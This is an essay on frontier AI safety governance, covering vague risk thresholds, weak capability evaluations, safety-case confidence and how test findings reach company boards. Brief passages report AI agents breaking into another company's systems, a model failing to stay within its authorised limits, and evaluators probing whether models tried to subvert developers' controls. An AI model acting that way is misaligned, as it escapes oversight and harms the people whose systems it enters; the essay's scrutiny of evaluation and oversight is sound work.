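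Anthropic's promises have become looser. The first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. The May 2025 version described a distance from a threshold, though "sufficiently far" is as vague as "appropriate". Version 3.0, from February 2026, separates what the company plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the recommendations unilaterally, because if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

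Anthropic also says that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. This is candid about how poor the tests are, but the lack of detail makes a shrinking margin harder for outsiders to notice, because an argument can change from one report to the next without any number changing. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi calls flexibility the policy's basic design principle and says that the change broke promises that many people had relied on for important decisions.

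Other developers have similar problems. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the policies of twelve companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" with no measurable condition, which makes it impossible to calculate how far a model is from a threshold.

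Stelling and colleagues scored companies on what they had written, so a company could behave better or worse than its score. They also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. They recommend building safety margins into thresholds because dangerous abilities may appear unexpectedly.

### From "on the cusp" to "Critical"

OpenAI's framework has two main thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A model rated High needs strong safeguards before release, and a model rated Critical also needs them during development. Between 2025 and 2026 the company moved from warning that it was near a threshold to acting as if it had crossed one:

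| Date | Model | OpenAI's description | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3 | "On the cusp" of High in biology | OpenAI did not rate it High |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High in biology, as a precaution | Release with the safeguards for High |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High in cybersecurity, as a precaution | Release with the safeguards for High |
| 7 August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | "Cannot rule out" Critical in cybersecurity | A pause in some internal work |
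| 1 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical in cybersecurity | Full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers only |

The February rating appears in OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*. Reuters reported the August statement in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, and OpenAI announced the September rating in *Path to Astra*. The August pause covered internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls. The Critical rating restricted the release but did not prevent it, since on 3 September OpenAI began giving selected customers access to a version of Astra that refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks.

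None of these phrases contains a probability. "Cannot rule out" means only that the chance is higher than whatever the company would treat as negligible. A simple model shows how widely that can vary. Suppose that unnecessary safeguards cost 1 unit and that missing a real danger costs *k* units. If *p* is the probability that the danger is real, the safeguards are worth having when *pk* is greater than 1 − *p*, or

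*p* > 1 / (1 + *k*)

A company that thinks a missed danger is 99 times as bad as unnecessary safeguards should add safeguards at any probability above 1%. One that thinks it is only four times as bad should wait until the probability is above 20%. Both might announce that they "cannot rule out" the danger, the first at 2% and the second at 25%.

A vague phrase like "cannot rule out" can still trigger precautions. OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra without having to state the odds, much as Anthropic had given Claude Opus 4 stronger safeguards without deciding whether it had crossed a threshold. Both companies treated uncertainty as a reason for caution. But executives also have to decide how long to delay a product and how much to spend on protecting it, and for those decisions a 2% risk is very different from a 25% risk.

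OpenAI moved from "cannot rule out" to "Critical" in 25 days. The wording does not show whether OpenAI found new evidence or had already thought in August that Astra was probably Critical. A rough probability on each date would have shown which.

People who shorten the message can also easily drop the word "precautionary". "OpenAI's first model rated High in cybersecurity" could describe a model that showed dangerous capabilities in tests or one whose tests were too weak to rule them out. The company needs better safeguards in the first case, and in the second it may also need better tests, which could show that the rating was unnecessary.

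Anthropic grades its risks in more detail, but still in words. The contents pages of its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, use "very unlikely", "unlikely", "somewhat unlikely", "somewhat likely" and "likely". They describe one kind of severe hidden misalignment, in which a model has harmful aims its developers have not detected, as "very unlikely", and catastrophic harm from such a model as "somewhat likely to be mitigated". On the scale American intelligence agencies use, "very unlikely" means 5% to 20%, which would be alarming for a potential catastrophe. An executive who reads only the headings has to guess whether Anthropic means something much lower. According to thezvi's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, published in October, METR questioned the methodology of a Risk Report but affirmed that the risk was low.

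### The threshold for novel weapons

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one concerns help for people with basic technical training, and Anthropic already applies the matching safeguards to several models. The higher one, CB-2, concerns weapons that do not yet exist. Under the July 2026 policy, a model crosses CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now limits the development of such weapons.

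Anthropic takes this to mean that a team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading universities could, with the model's help, design and use a weapon that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred specialists in the world. The weapon would have to be able to cause harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic judges whether the team would otherwise need the specialist by imagining a world with only the AI models of 2023, so that the baseline does not rise as newer models spread.

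Anthropic wrote in its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It still judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. Under the July wording, both statements can be true, because a model might save a skilled team months of work and the team might still need the specialist to proceed. But a director who heard only "threshold not reached" would probably not guess that the model could give such teams significant help.

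The wording of a threshold can also change between reports. In its August report, Anthropic listed CB-2 among the thresholds it had updated since the previous Risk Report. Readers comparing "not reached" findings in two reports therefore need to check that both use the same version of the threshold.

Anthropic reached the same conclusion about a later model, Mythos 5.1. Outside reviewers who examined the public evidence agreed that the model was unlikely to have crossed CB-2 but thought the evidence was thin. Anthropic had relied mainly on experts who worked with the model and found it lacked strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and a reliable sense of when its technical advice was right. The reviewers thought fewer than ten experts might have taken part, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons.

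Very small groups can miss a lot. Suppose that *n* experts, chosen at random, all judge that a model could not replace a specialist. With 95% confidence, the share of all such experts who would disagree could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For three experts, that is 63%, and for ten it is 26%. Anthropic's experts also gave detailed criticism, and three good explanations of why a model fails are more informative than three verdicts. Still, with so few people, the result depends heavily on who they were and how hard they tried to make the model succeed.

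The reviewers also questioned an automated test of the model's ability to analyse and design RNA sequences. Human participants had two to three hours. The model could use tools for up to two hours and had an allowance of one million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The reviewers estimated that the people had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. Models often do better on hard tasks with a larger allowance, so a tight one could have lowered the score and made the safety margin look wider than it was.

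Anthropic disclosed no outside testing of Mythos 5.1 for chemical and biological risks, though it gave outsiders an early version to test for other dangers, including the risk of the model acting on its own. The reviewers wanted someone independent to see the unpublished evidence, as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio had done for an earlier Risk Report. They agreed with Anthropic, but their agreement is weaker evidence than a separate test would be, because they worked from evidence Anthropic had chosen to publish.

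### High scores and missing explanations

Stein-Perlman (2025) made the fullest early criticism of such findings in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. He argued that companies published strong test results and declared their models safe without explaining how the results supported that conclusion.

OpenAI's report on o3 was one of his main examples. The model did well on the first of four biology tests and matched or substantially outperformed human experts on the other three. OpenAI still concluded that the model was only "on the cusp" of being able to meaningfully help novices, without saying what result would have changed that conclusion. Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not yet enable consistent progress through the hardest stages of making a weapon. It published the model's scores on six multiple-choice tests but no human scores for comparison.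 In cybersecurity, OpenAI said its models did not succeed often enough on professional-level hacking exercises to be dangerous, although one of them had solved 70% of those exercises.

A high score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, because a model that answers exam questions well may be poor at guiding someone through months of laboratory work. The companies may have had good reasons of that kind. But unless they say which score would worry them, nobody can tell whether 70% leaves a wide safety margin or none.

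Stein-Perlman also argued that the scores were too low, because companies had not tried hard enough to bring out what their models could do:

| Developer and test | Lower score | Higher score | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, one set of cybersecurity tests | 5% | 100% | Other researchers improved the method |
| Google DeepMind, AI research test | about 0.15 | about 0.72 | The model got several attempts |
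| Anthropic, AI research tests | 0.21 | 0.51 | METR had already tested the same model with its own method and got the higher score |

If Google DeepMind had set a warning level of 0.5 on its test, the lower score would have been comfortably below it and the higher one well above it. An error that large can use up any margin a developer is likely to set. He acknowledged that the examples are the worst cases he could find, so they do not show the size of the typical error. Anthropic had also warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's.

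One reader replied that very demanding thresholds were reasonable because tests of that period did not require models to remember things over long periods or to keep learning, so high scores exaggerated how useful the models would be in practice. Companies could tolerate high scores for this reason, but they would need to state and test it. The same reader could not see why, on that view, Anthropic had treated Claude Opus 4 as possibly dangerous and Claude Sonnet 4 as safe.

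The EU's code addresses part of the complaint. Companies that sign it must tell the AI Office how they scored each relevant test and how the results compare with human performance. They must also supply at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test. These would help an official see whether the model failed because the task was too hard or because it put its answer in the wrong format.

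### Why 95% confidence is hard to reach

The kind of explanation Stein-Perlman wanted is close to what engineers call a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Barrett, Fox and colleagues asked how sure a decision-maker could be of such an argument's conclusion in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025).

The study covers one small part of a published template for cyber risks. The main claim in that part is that the developer would detect a new type of AI-enabled cyberattack and take the AI system offline within seven days. This depends on three other claims: that monitoring detects the attack within one day, that staff revise the safety case within the next five, and that they switch the system off within one more. Each of the three needs evidence and an assumption that the evidence is relevant. A final assumption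 connects the three to the main claim, for a total of seven components.

If all seven must hold and they are independent, the probability of the whole is their product. For each to have the same confidence *c* and the whole to reach 95%,

*c*^7 = 0.95, so *c* = 99.3%

Barrett and colleagues thought that experts would find it extremely difficult to justify such high confidence in any of these claims. When they tried more modest figures of between 60% and 90%, purely as an illustration, confidence in the whole fell to about 17%. A complete safety case has many more components, which makes the problem worse:

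| Components | Confidence needed in each for 95% overall | Overall confidence if each is 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 99.3% | 70% |
| 20 | 99.7% | 36% |
| 50 | 99.9% | 8% |

The result depends on how the components are related. If the same problem, such as a monitoring team that is too small, would defeat all seven, their doubts overlap and 95% confidence in each could be enough. The researchers also tried a more cautious method that adds up the doubts. To keep the total doubt to 5%, each of the seven components can have only about 0.7%, which again means 99.3% confidence in each. This guarantees at least 95% confidence overall whether or not the components are independent, but it may be stricter than necessary.

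A developer can also add a second argument for the same conclusion. If two independent arguments each have an 80% chance of being sound, and either would be enough, the chance that at least one is sound is 96%. A backup pump improves safety in the same way. This approach has the same weakness as the reactor study, because one mistaken assumption could defeat both arguments.

Multiplying probabilities also gives a lower number to a team that breaks its argument into more steps, so that others can check it, than to a team that hides the same doubts inside a few broad claims. An executive comparing the two numbers might therefore prefer the less careful safety case. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who developed the method, recommend using it to compare versions of an argument rather than to calculate a trustworthy overall figure. Barrett and colleagues agree, but they found that trying to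 assign the probabilities still helped expose weak points in the safety case.

### Showing doubt to executives

For executives deciding whether to release a model, Barrett and colleagues recommend a diagram that separately rates the quality of the evidence and of the argument, the degree of scientific agreement, and the numerical confidence. A short text would explain the diagram and define its terms. For instance, it might define "unacceptable risk" as more than a stated chance of losing a stated number of lives or amount of money.

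Separate ratings could help when a single figure would mislead. A safety case might have good evidence and sound reasoning but low numerical confidence, because small doubts have accumulated over many steps. An executive who saw only "17%" might order more tests of everything, whereas one who saw the diagram would ask why the number was so low.

The researchers did not test the diagram on executives or anyone else. They cite earlier work supporting clear visual information, and say that designers should test each display in randomised trials or with groups of intended readers. The experiments with intelligence phrases support one part of their advice, putting numbers next to words. Those experiments did not test diagrams, and their participants were not deciding whether to release a product.

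Some of the advice is also hard to put into practice. Barrett and colleagues suggest showing executives a risk curve of how likely different amounts of harm are, but they acknowledge that they could not produce one from their own analysis.

They also advise describing a risk as a 10% chance of harm instead of a 90% chance of no harm, because studies of medical treatment suggest that people accept more risk when the wording is positive. Following this advice would use a framing effect to make executives more cautious. An analyst who wants to inform them without steering them could give both numbers.

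A trial of the diagram would need to test whether it helps executives tell a sound safety case from a flawed one, not only whether they like it or feel they understand it. Researchers could give each executive one sound safety case and one with a serious flaw, either with the diagram or as text alone. If the diagram made executives more confident in both cases, it would do more harm than good.

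## How risk findings reach executives and boards in AI companies

Barrett and colleagues designed their diagram for executives who decide whether to release a model. Before those executives see anything, staff have to test the model, interpret the scores and write a summary, and the board is often the last to see it. Anthropic and OpenAI have published most of the formal steps. Much less is public about what people inside the companies tell each other, so the evidence that internal reporting is biased comes from a few disputed episodes and from research in other organisations.

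### Who tests, who decides and what the board sees

Three documents describe the formal route: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (February 2025 version). In May 2026, OpenAI still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
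|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the summary | Internal experts draft a Risk Report | Staff compile reports on capabilities and safeguards | Staff draw up a response plan when a model reaches a warning level |
| Who reviews it | Other employees, and usually trusted outsiders | The Safety Advisory Group | One or more internal councils |
| Who decides | The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The CEO, or someone the CEO designates | Not clearly specified |
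| What the board gets | The report and the internal criticism, after the decision | Briefings from leadership, and more reports if it asks | Not specified |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who oversees its Responsible Scaling Policy, decides with the CEO whether the risk assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead. They send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors. The directors usually learn of a decision after executives have made it, but they see the criticism, unlike the officials with authority over the Challenger launch, who never heard the engineers' objections.

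The two executives need the board and the trust to approve a report in advance only if Anthropic thinks the whole industry is creating a high risk and justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that its own models add little to that risk.

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, not with each new model. It promises a separate public analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, but the rule about notifying the board applies to Risk Reports. Directors could therefore wait months for the full report on a model that customers are already using.

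OpenAI staff run automated tests with preset warning levels. An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership appoints the panel's members for one-year terms and can make decisions without consulting them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recommends removing this power to override the panel. Even then, the panel would still depend on the executives who appoint it, unless OpenAI also changed how members are appointed.

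OpenAI's board can reverse decisions, and its Safety and Security Committee can review them and demand reports. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was a member when the company created the committee (OpenAI, 2024). The company later made it independent under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. According to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, company leadership briefs the committee on safety evaluations for major releases. The committee therefore hears first from the people whose decisions it is meant to check, and it has to know enough to request more information.

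OpenAI's reporting lines below the board have changed since it wrote the framework. Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı* reports that in July 2026 the head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left and the safety department came under Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety. OpenAI's research chief said the merger would give safety engineers an earlier say in design and launch decisions. It also lets one executive settle a conflict between research and safety before anyone above her hears of it. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team that month, but OpenAI says the team remains.

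Google DeepMind's 2025 framework sends response plans to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" and names three internal councils as examples. Google did not specify which council makes the final decision, or when a finding would reach the board of Alphabet, its parent company. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute still found it unclear which body could halt a deployment independently of executives.

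Stelling and colleagues scored twelve AI companies' policies. The median score for having an executive risk officer was 0%, though Anthropic scored 75%, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. A company may have an internal auditor that its policy doesn't mention, but then outsiders cannot hold the company to that arrangement.

### What changed at Anthropic in February 2026

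In its first policy, from 2023, Anthropic expected its board to approve the tests in advance. It dropped this in 2024 because the best tests changed too often. It also asked staff to write reports on each model's capabilities and safeguards. Version 3.0, in February 2026, introduced Risk Reports, which cover all the company's public models at once and must explain why the benefits justify the risks.

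Anthropic also dropped its earlier promise to pause when its safeguards were inadequate, so executives can now acknowledge a high risk and continue. GovAI points out that this lets Anthropic signal that industry-wide risk is unacceptable even when it decides to proceed. Because an alarming conclusion no longer halts development, authors probably face less pressure to reach a reassuring one, but an alarming conclusion also gives the board less protection.

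Later versions changed who can check a report. In April the trust gained the right to request an outside review and to approve the reviewers. In July Anthropic narrowed the readership of the unredacted report from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people, so fewer employees can now notice if a caveat is left out. Anthropic said that some material was too sensitive to share widely in a growing company.

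An outside review is required only if the trust requests one, or if a report has significant redactions and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so directors may have finished considering it before they see the reviewers' comments. Anthropic says it will try to move towards having the review finished first.

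### How a true report can mislead

An accurate report can still mislead a director through its choice of baseline. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to show how the company complies with new laws, measures how much a model helps novices relative to the tools available in 2021. Suppose that 2% of novices would succeed at a dangerous task with those tools, 8% with AI models already on sale, and 10% with a new model. The new model makes success five times as likely as it was with the 2021 tools, but only 1.25 times as likely as it is with models already on sale.

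OpenAI's 2021 baseline is the more cautious one, like the fixed 2023 baseline in Anthropic's CB-2 threshold. But OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk that other companies' models already create. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI announces the change and stays more protective than the competitor. An executive told that a model "adds little risk" needs to ask what the author compared it with.

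The effort that testers put into drawing out a model's abilities can matter even more. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) recounts a 2024 review of its own compliance, which found that some tests had left out basic techniques, such as giving the model several attempts and keeping the best answer. If a model solves a task one time in five, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is

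1 − 0.8^10 = 89%

A report could truthfully give the model's success rate as 20% or as 89%. Anthropic's internal report disclosed the missing techniques, and the company thought it unlikely that their absence had made the model look much weaker than it was. OpenAI treats the result of any single round of testing as a lower bound, so its executives should read "20%" as "at least 20%".

Staff may also check unwelcome results more thoroughly than welcome ones. Suppose a model is dangerous, and a test wrongly clears it 20% of the time. If staff repeat the test up to twice after alarming results, but stop and report the first reassuring one, the chance of clearing the model rises to 1 − 0.8^3, or 49%. OpenAI's rules allow a milder imbalance. The Safety Advisory Group can close the matter when scores stay below the warning levels, and can order a deeper investigation when it wants more evidence.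 Reassuring results are therefore less likely to be rechecked, although this is a sensible way to save effort and the deeper investigation may confirm the danger.

Companies can move a threshold after seeing results. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research in April and July 2026, and its threshold for novel weapons in May. In July it specified that a model would not cross the research threshold if AI only offset a slowdown from other causes and overall progress stayed constant. Nothing public shows that Anthropic made any of these changes to escape an unwelcome result, and it lists each one in a changelog.

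Caveats are lost just as easily. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold in use at the time, but added that ruling this out required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". A summary that left out this caveat would still be accurate, but its readers would not learn that the determination relied on subjective assessments.

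Deadlines limit what testers can find, so a report of no dangerous capability after a short test may mainly reflect a lack of time to look. Anthropic reported in its 2024 review that one round of tests finished three days late because staff were improving their methods. The company responded by extending the interval between rounds from three months to six. In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of its GPT-4o model into one week to meet a launch date, and that some staff were unhappy. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged the strain on employees.

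### Research on bad news and optimistic forecasts

In *On Reluctance to Communicate Undesirable Information* (1970), the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser studied how people pass on bad news. Students learned that another participant should phone home for either good or bad news. They passed on the whole message more often when the news was good, and when it was bad they tended to mention the call but leave out what it was about. Rosen and Tesser called this the MUM effect, for "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages".

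In a 1987 experiment by Charles Bond and Evan Anderson, students hesitated to tell a stranger about a failed test when the stranger could see them, but not when the students were out of sight. The students had nothing to lose by sharing the news. Written reports may therefore leave out less bad news than conversations do, which is a reason for directors to read the testers' own document as well as hear a briefing.

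Employees have stronger motives for silence than the students did. In a 2003 study, Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees, and 85% recalled at least one time they felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. Many feared being seen as troublemakers. The sample was small, and the interviews relied on memory and did not measure how often people stayed silent.

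Bent Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl examined estimates instead of conversations. In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002), they compared forecast and actual costs for 258 transport projects worth about $90 billion:

| Type of project | Number | Average cost overrun |
|---|---|---|
| Railways | 58 | 45% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 33 | 34% |
| Roads | 167 | 20% |
| All | 258 | 28% |

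Costs exceeded the forecast in 86% of the projects, and forecasts had not improved in 70 years. The researchers argued that honest mistakes would include overestimates as well as underestimates and would shrink as forecasters learned, so they concluded that promoters had deliberately misled decision-makers. In interviews that support this conclusion, planners told the planning scholar Martin Wachs that they had repeatedly revised forecasts because their superiors were not satisfied with the numbers.

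Jonas Eliasson and Mogens Fosgerau offered a more innocent explanation in 2013. Suppose two projects will each cost 100, and honest forecasters are equally likely to predict 80 or 120 for each. If officials always build the one that looks cheaper, the average forecast for the projects they build is 90, so costs overrun by 11% even though nobody has deliberately lowered a forecast. The same could happen in AI if a company tests several versions of a model and releases the one that looks safest. On average, that version will be somewhat more dangerous than its test results suggested.

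Research on students and railways gives boards a reason to check the information they receive, but it cannot show how distorted that information is in an AI company or how much to correct it. Some safety testers, whose job is to find problems, might exaggerate a danger to win attention or a larger budget. The critics in the Team B exercise pushed estimates too high.

### What OpenAI's board was told before November 2023

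On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned within five days, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

Helen Toner, one of those directors, said on The TED AI Show in May 2024 that Altman had on multiple occasions given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. As a result, she said, the directors could hardly tell how well the processes worked or what needed to change. The journalist Keach Hagey described an example in The Wall Street Journal in March 2025. By her account, Altman told the board that an internal safety panel had approved three contested additions to GPT-4, but when Toner asked for the paperwork, she found that the panel had approved only one.

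Bret Taylor, who by then chaired the board, replied to Toner that the law firm WilmerHale had reviewed the dismissal and concluded that the earlier board had not based its decision on concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. OpenAI's published summary of the review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust.

Taylor's reply addresses why the directors removed Altman but does not settle whether Altman's statements to them about safety processes were accurate. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, so outsiders cannot check whether the lawyers examined that question. Both accounts could be right, since directors might lose trust in a chief executive partly because of inaccurate statements about safety while still thinking the products safe enough to sell.

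The dispute is about whether a review took place, and neither side claims that anyone altered a test result or risk estimate. If Hagey's account is correct, the board learned the truth because one director asked for a document instead of relying on a spoken summary.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report of 28 September that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The decision came after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do. An unwelcome result therefore reached someone who could stop a commercially valuable release and who acted on it.

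This is the best public evidence that bad news can rise through an AI company. It fits what Glaese had said in August about training work that fell short of new safety requirements. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes her saying that staff could not proceed for "as long as it takes".

But the decision came at an unusual time. OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems in July, and in August OpenAI paused some of its training and part of its work on Astra, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework*. Executives therefore had strong and obvious reasons to heed a warning. The finding was also easy to convey, because testers can show an executive a record of a model exceeding its limits. It is harder to convey that the tests a model passed were weak. It is unclear from the published accounts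 who wrote the summary, what the Safety Advisory Group recommended or whether the board took part.

### Documented and inferred claims

| Claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic left basic techniques out of some 2024 tests | Its own published review | Documented, and disclosed internally at the time |
| Anthropic revised thresholds between reports | Its changelog | Documented, with no evidence that it did so to avoid a result |
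| OpenAI's board received inaccurate information about safety processes before November 2023 | A former director's account and later reporting | Alleged by a participant, with no published independent finding |
| OpenAI shortened the GPT-4o tests to meet a launch date | Staff accounts in The Washington Post | Reported, though OpenAI denies cutting corners |
| Staff at AI companies soften bad news for executives | Experiments and studies elsewhere | Inferred |
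| A biased summary led an AI company to release a dangerous model | None public | Speculation |

None of this shows that internal reports are usually fair. The companies do not publish the papers their boards read, so outsiders could rarely tell if one was slanted.

### What outside evaluators would add

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman promised to do the same. An evaluator who can read training records and talk to staff could compare the testers' results with the summary executives received, which nobody can do from a published report.

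According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, but the terms so far do not amount to employee-level access. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months to examine whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' controls, and whether models have tried to do so during internal use. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may remove confidential information from them, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not remove material simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo has independent proof. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

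People interviewed for Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* said that in early October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their own conclusions, but that it would keep the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve whole texts.

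The negotiations were about what the public may read, but a company has little reason to hide trade secrets from its own directors. A board could ask for every evaluator's unredacted report and meet the evaluators without executives present. Directors would then have a second account of the same evidence, which a Risk Report does not necessarily give Anthropic's board.

Directors would also need to know who paid for the report. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, which belongs to the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic is paying for the work, and *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide) notes that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic has discussed pilots with non-profits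 that would fund their own work.

### Auditors and board committees

Six companies signed an accord at the White House on 29 September. It commits them to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The Associated Press reports that it also covers internal controls and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

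OpenAI already had such a committee, so the accord adds little there. It could matter more at Google, where the safety framework's link to Alphabet's board is unclear. But a committee learns little from a briefing it cannot check, and an auditor can check it only by examining the tests themselves. Anthropic already commissions an outside review about once a year, but it covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its conclusions were right. Such a review could confirm that the board received a report on time without revealing that the tests behind it were too easy.

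Illinois will require audits from 2028. Companies will not be able to drop these as they could a voluntary pledge, but the requirement will not help boards with models released before then. Audits will also be limited by what tests can show. Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the specific settings tested. An audit could reveal that a summary overstated the evidence, but it could not supply missing evidence about how the model behaves in other settings.

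### Whistleblowers and a direct line to the board

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to let safety staff report serious dangers anonymously. Developers must share these reports and their responses with their officers and directors at least every quarter. The law protects employees who reasonably believe there is a specific and substantial danger to the public, or a breach of the act. Someone who only thinks a summary is too optimistic might not be protected.

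Anthropic's own policy is broader in one respect, because staff can report any suspected breach of it. The board gets quarterly updates on these reports whether or not investigators confirm them. At least one director must receive any report about the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop employees from raising safety concerns in public.

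These channels work only if employees are willing to use them. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. Even if OpenAI's account is right, employees who believe Balesni's may keep quiet, so a board that receives no complaints cannot tell whether there are problems.

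If boards met regularly with the people who run the safety tests, raising concerns would take less courage. Audit committees of companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange must similarly meet with internal auditors separately from management. Because these meetings are routine, auditors can attend without bypassing their managers. Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's framework requires an equivalent meeting with safety testers, although either board could arrange one without a law requiring it.

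Directors would still be hearing from people with their own outlook, and few directors can judge a biology test. They could ask for information that takes little expertise to interpret: the warning level staff set before the test, the score, the number of attempts the model had, and the name of anyone who disagreed with the conclusion. The meeting would also have to happen before the release. Anthropic's board normally receives the Risk Report after executives have approved it, so the company would have to change that order as well as add a meeting.
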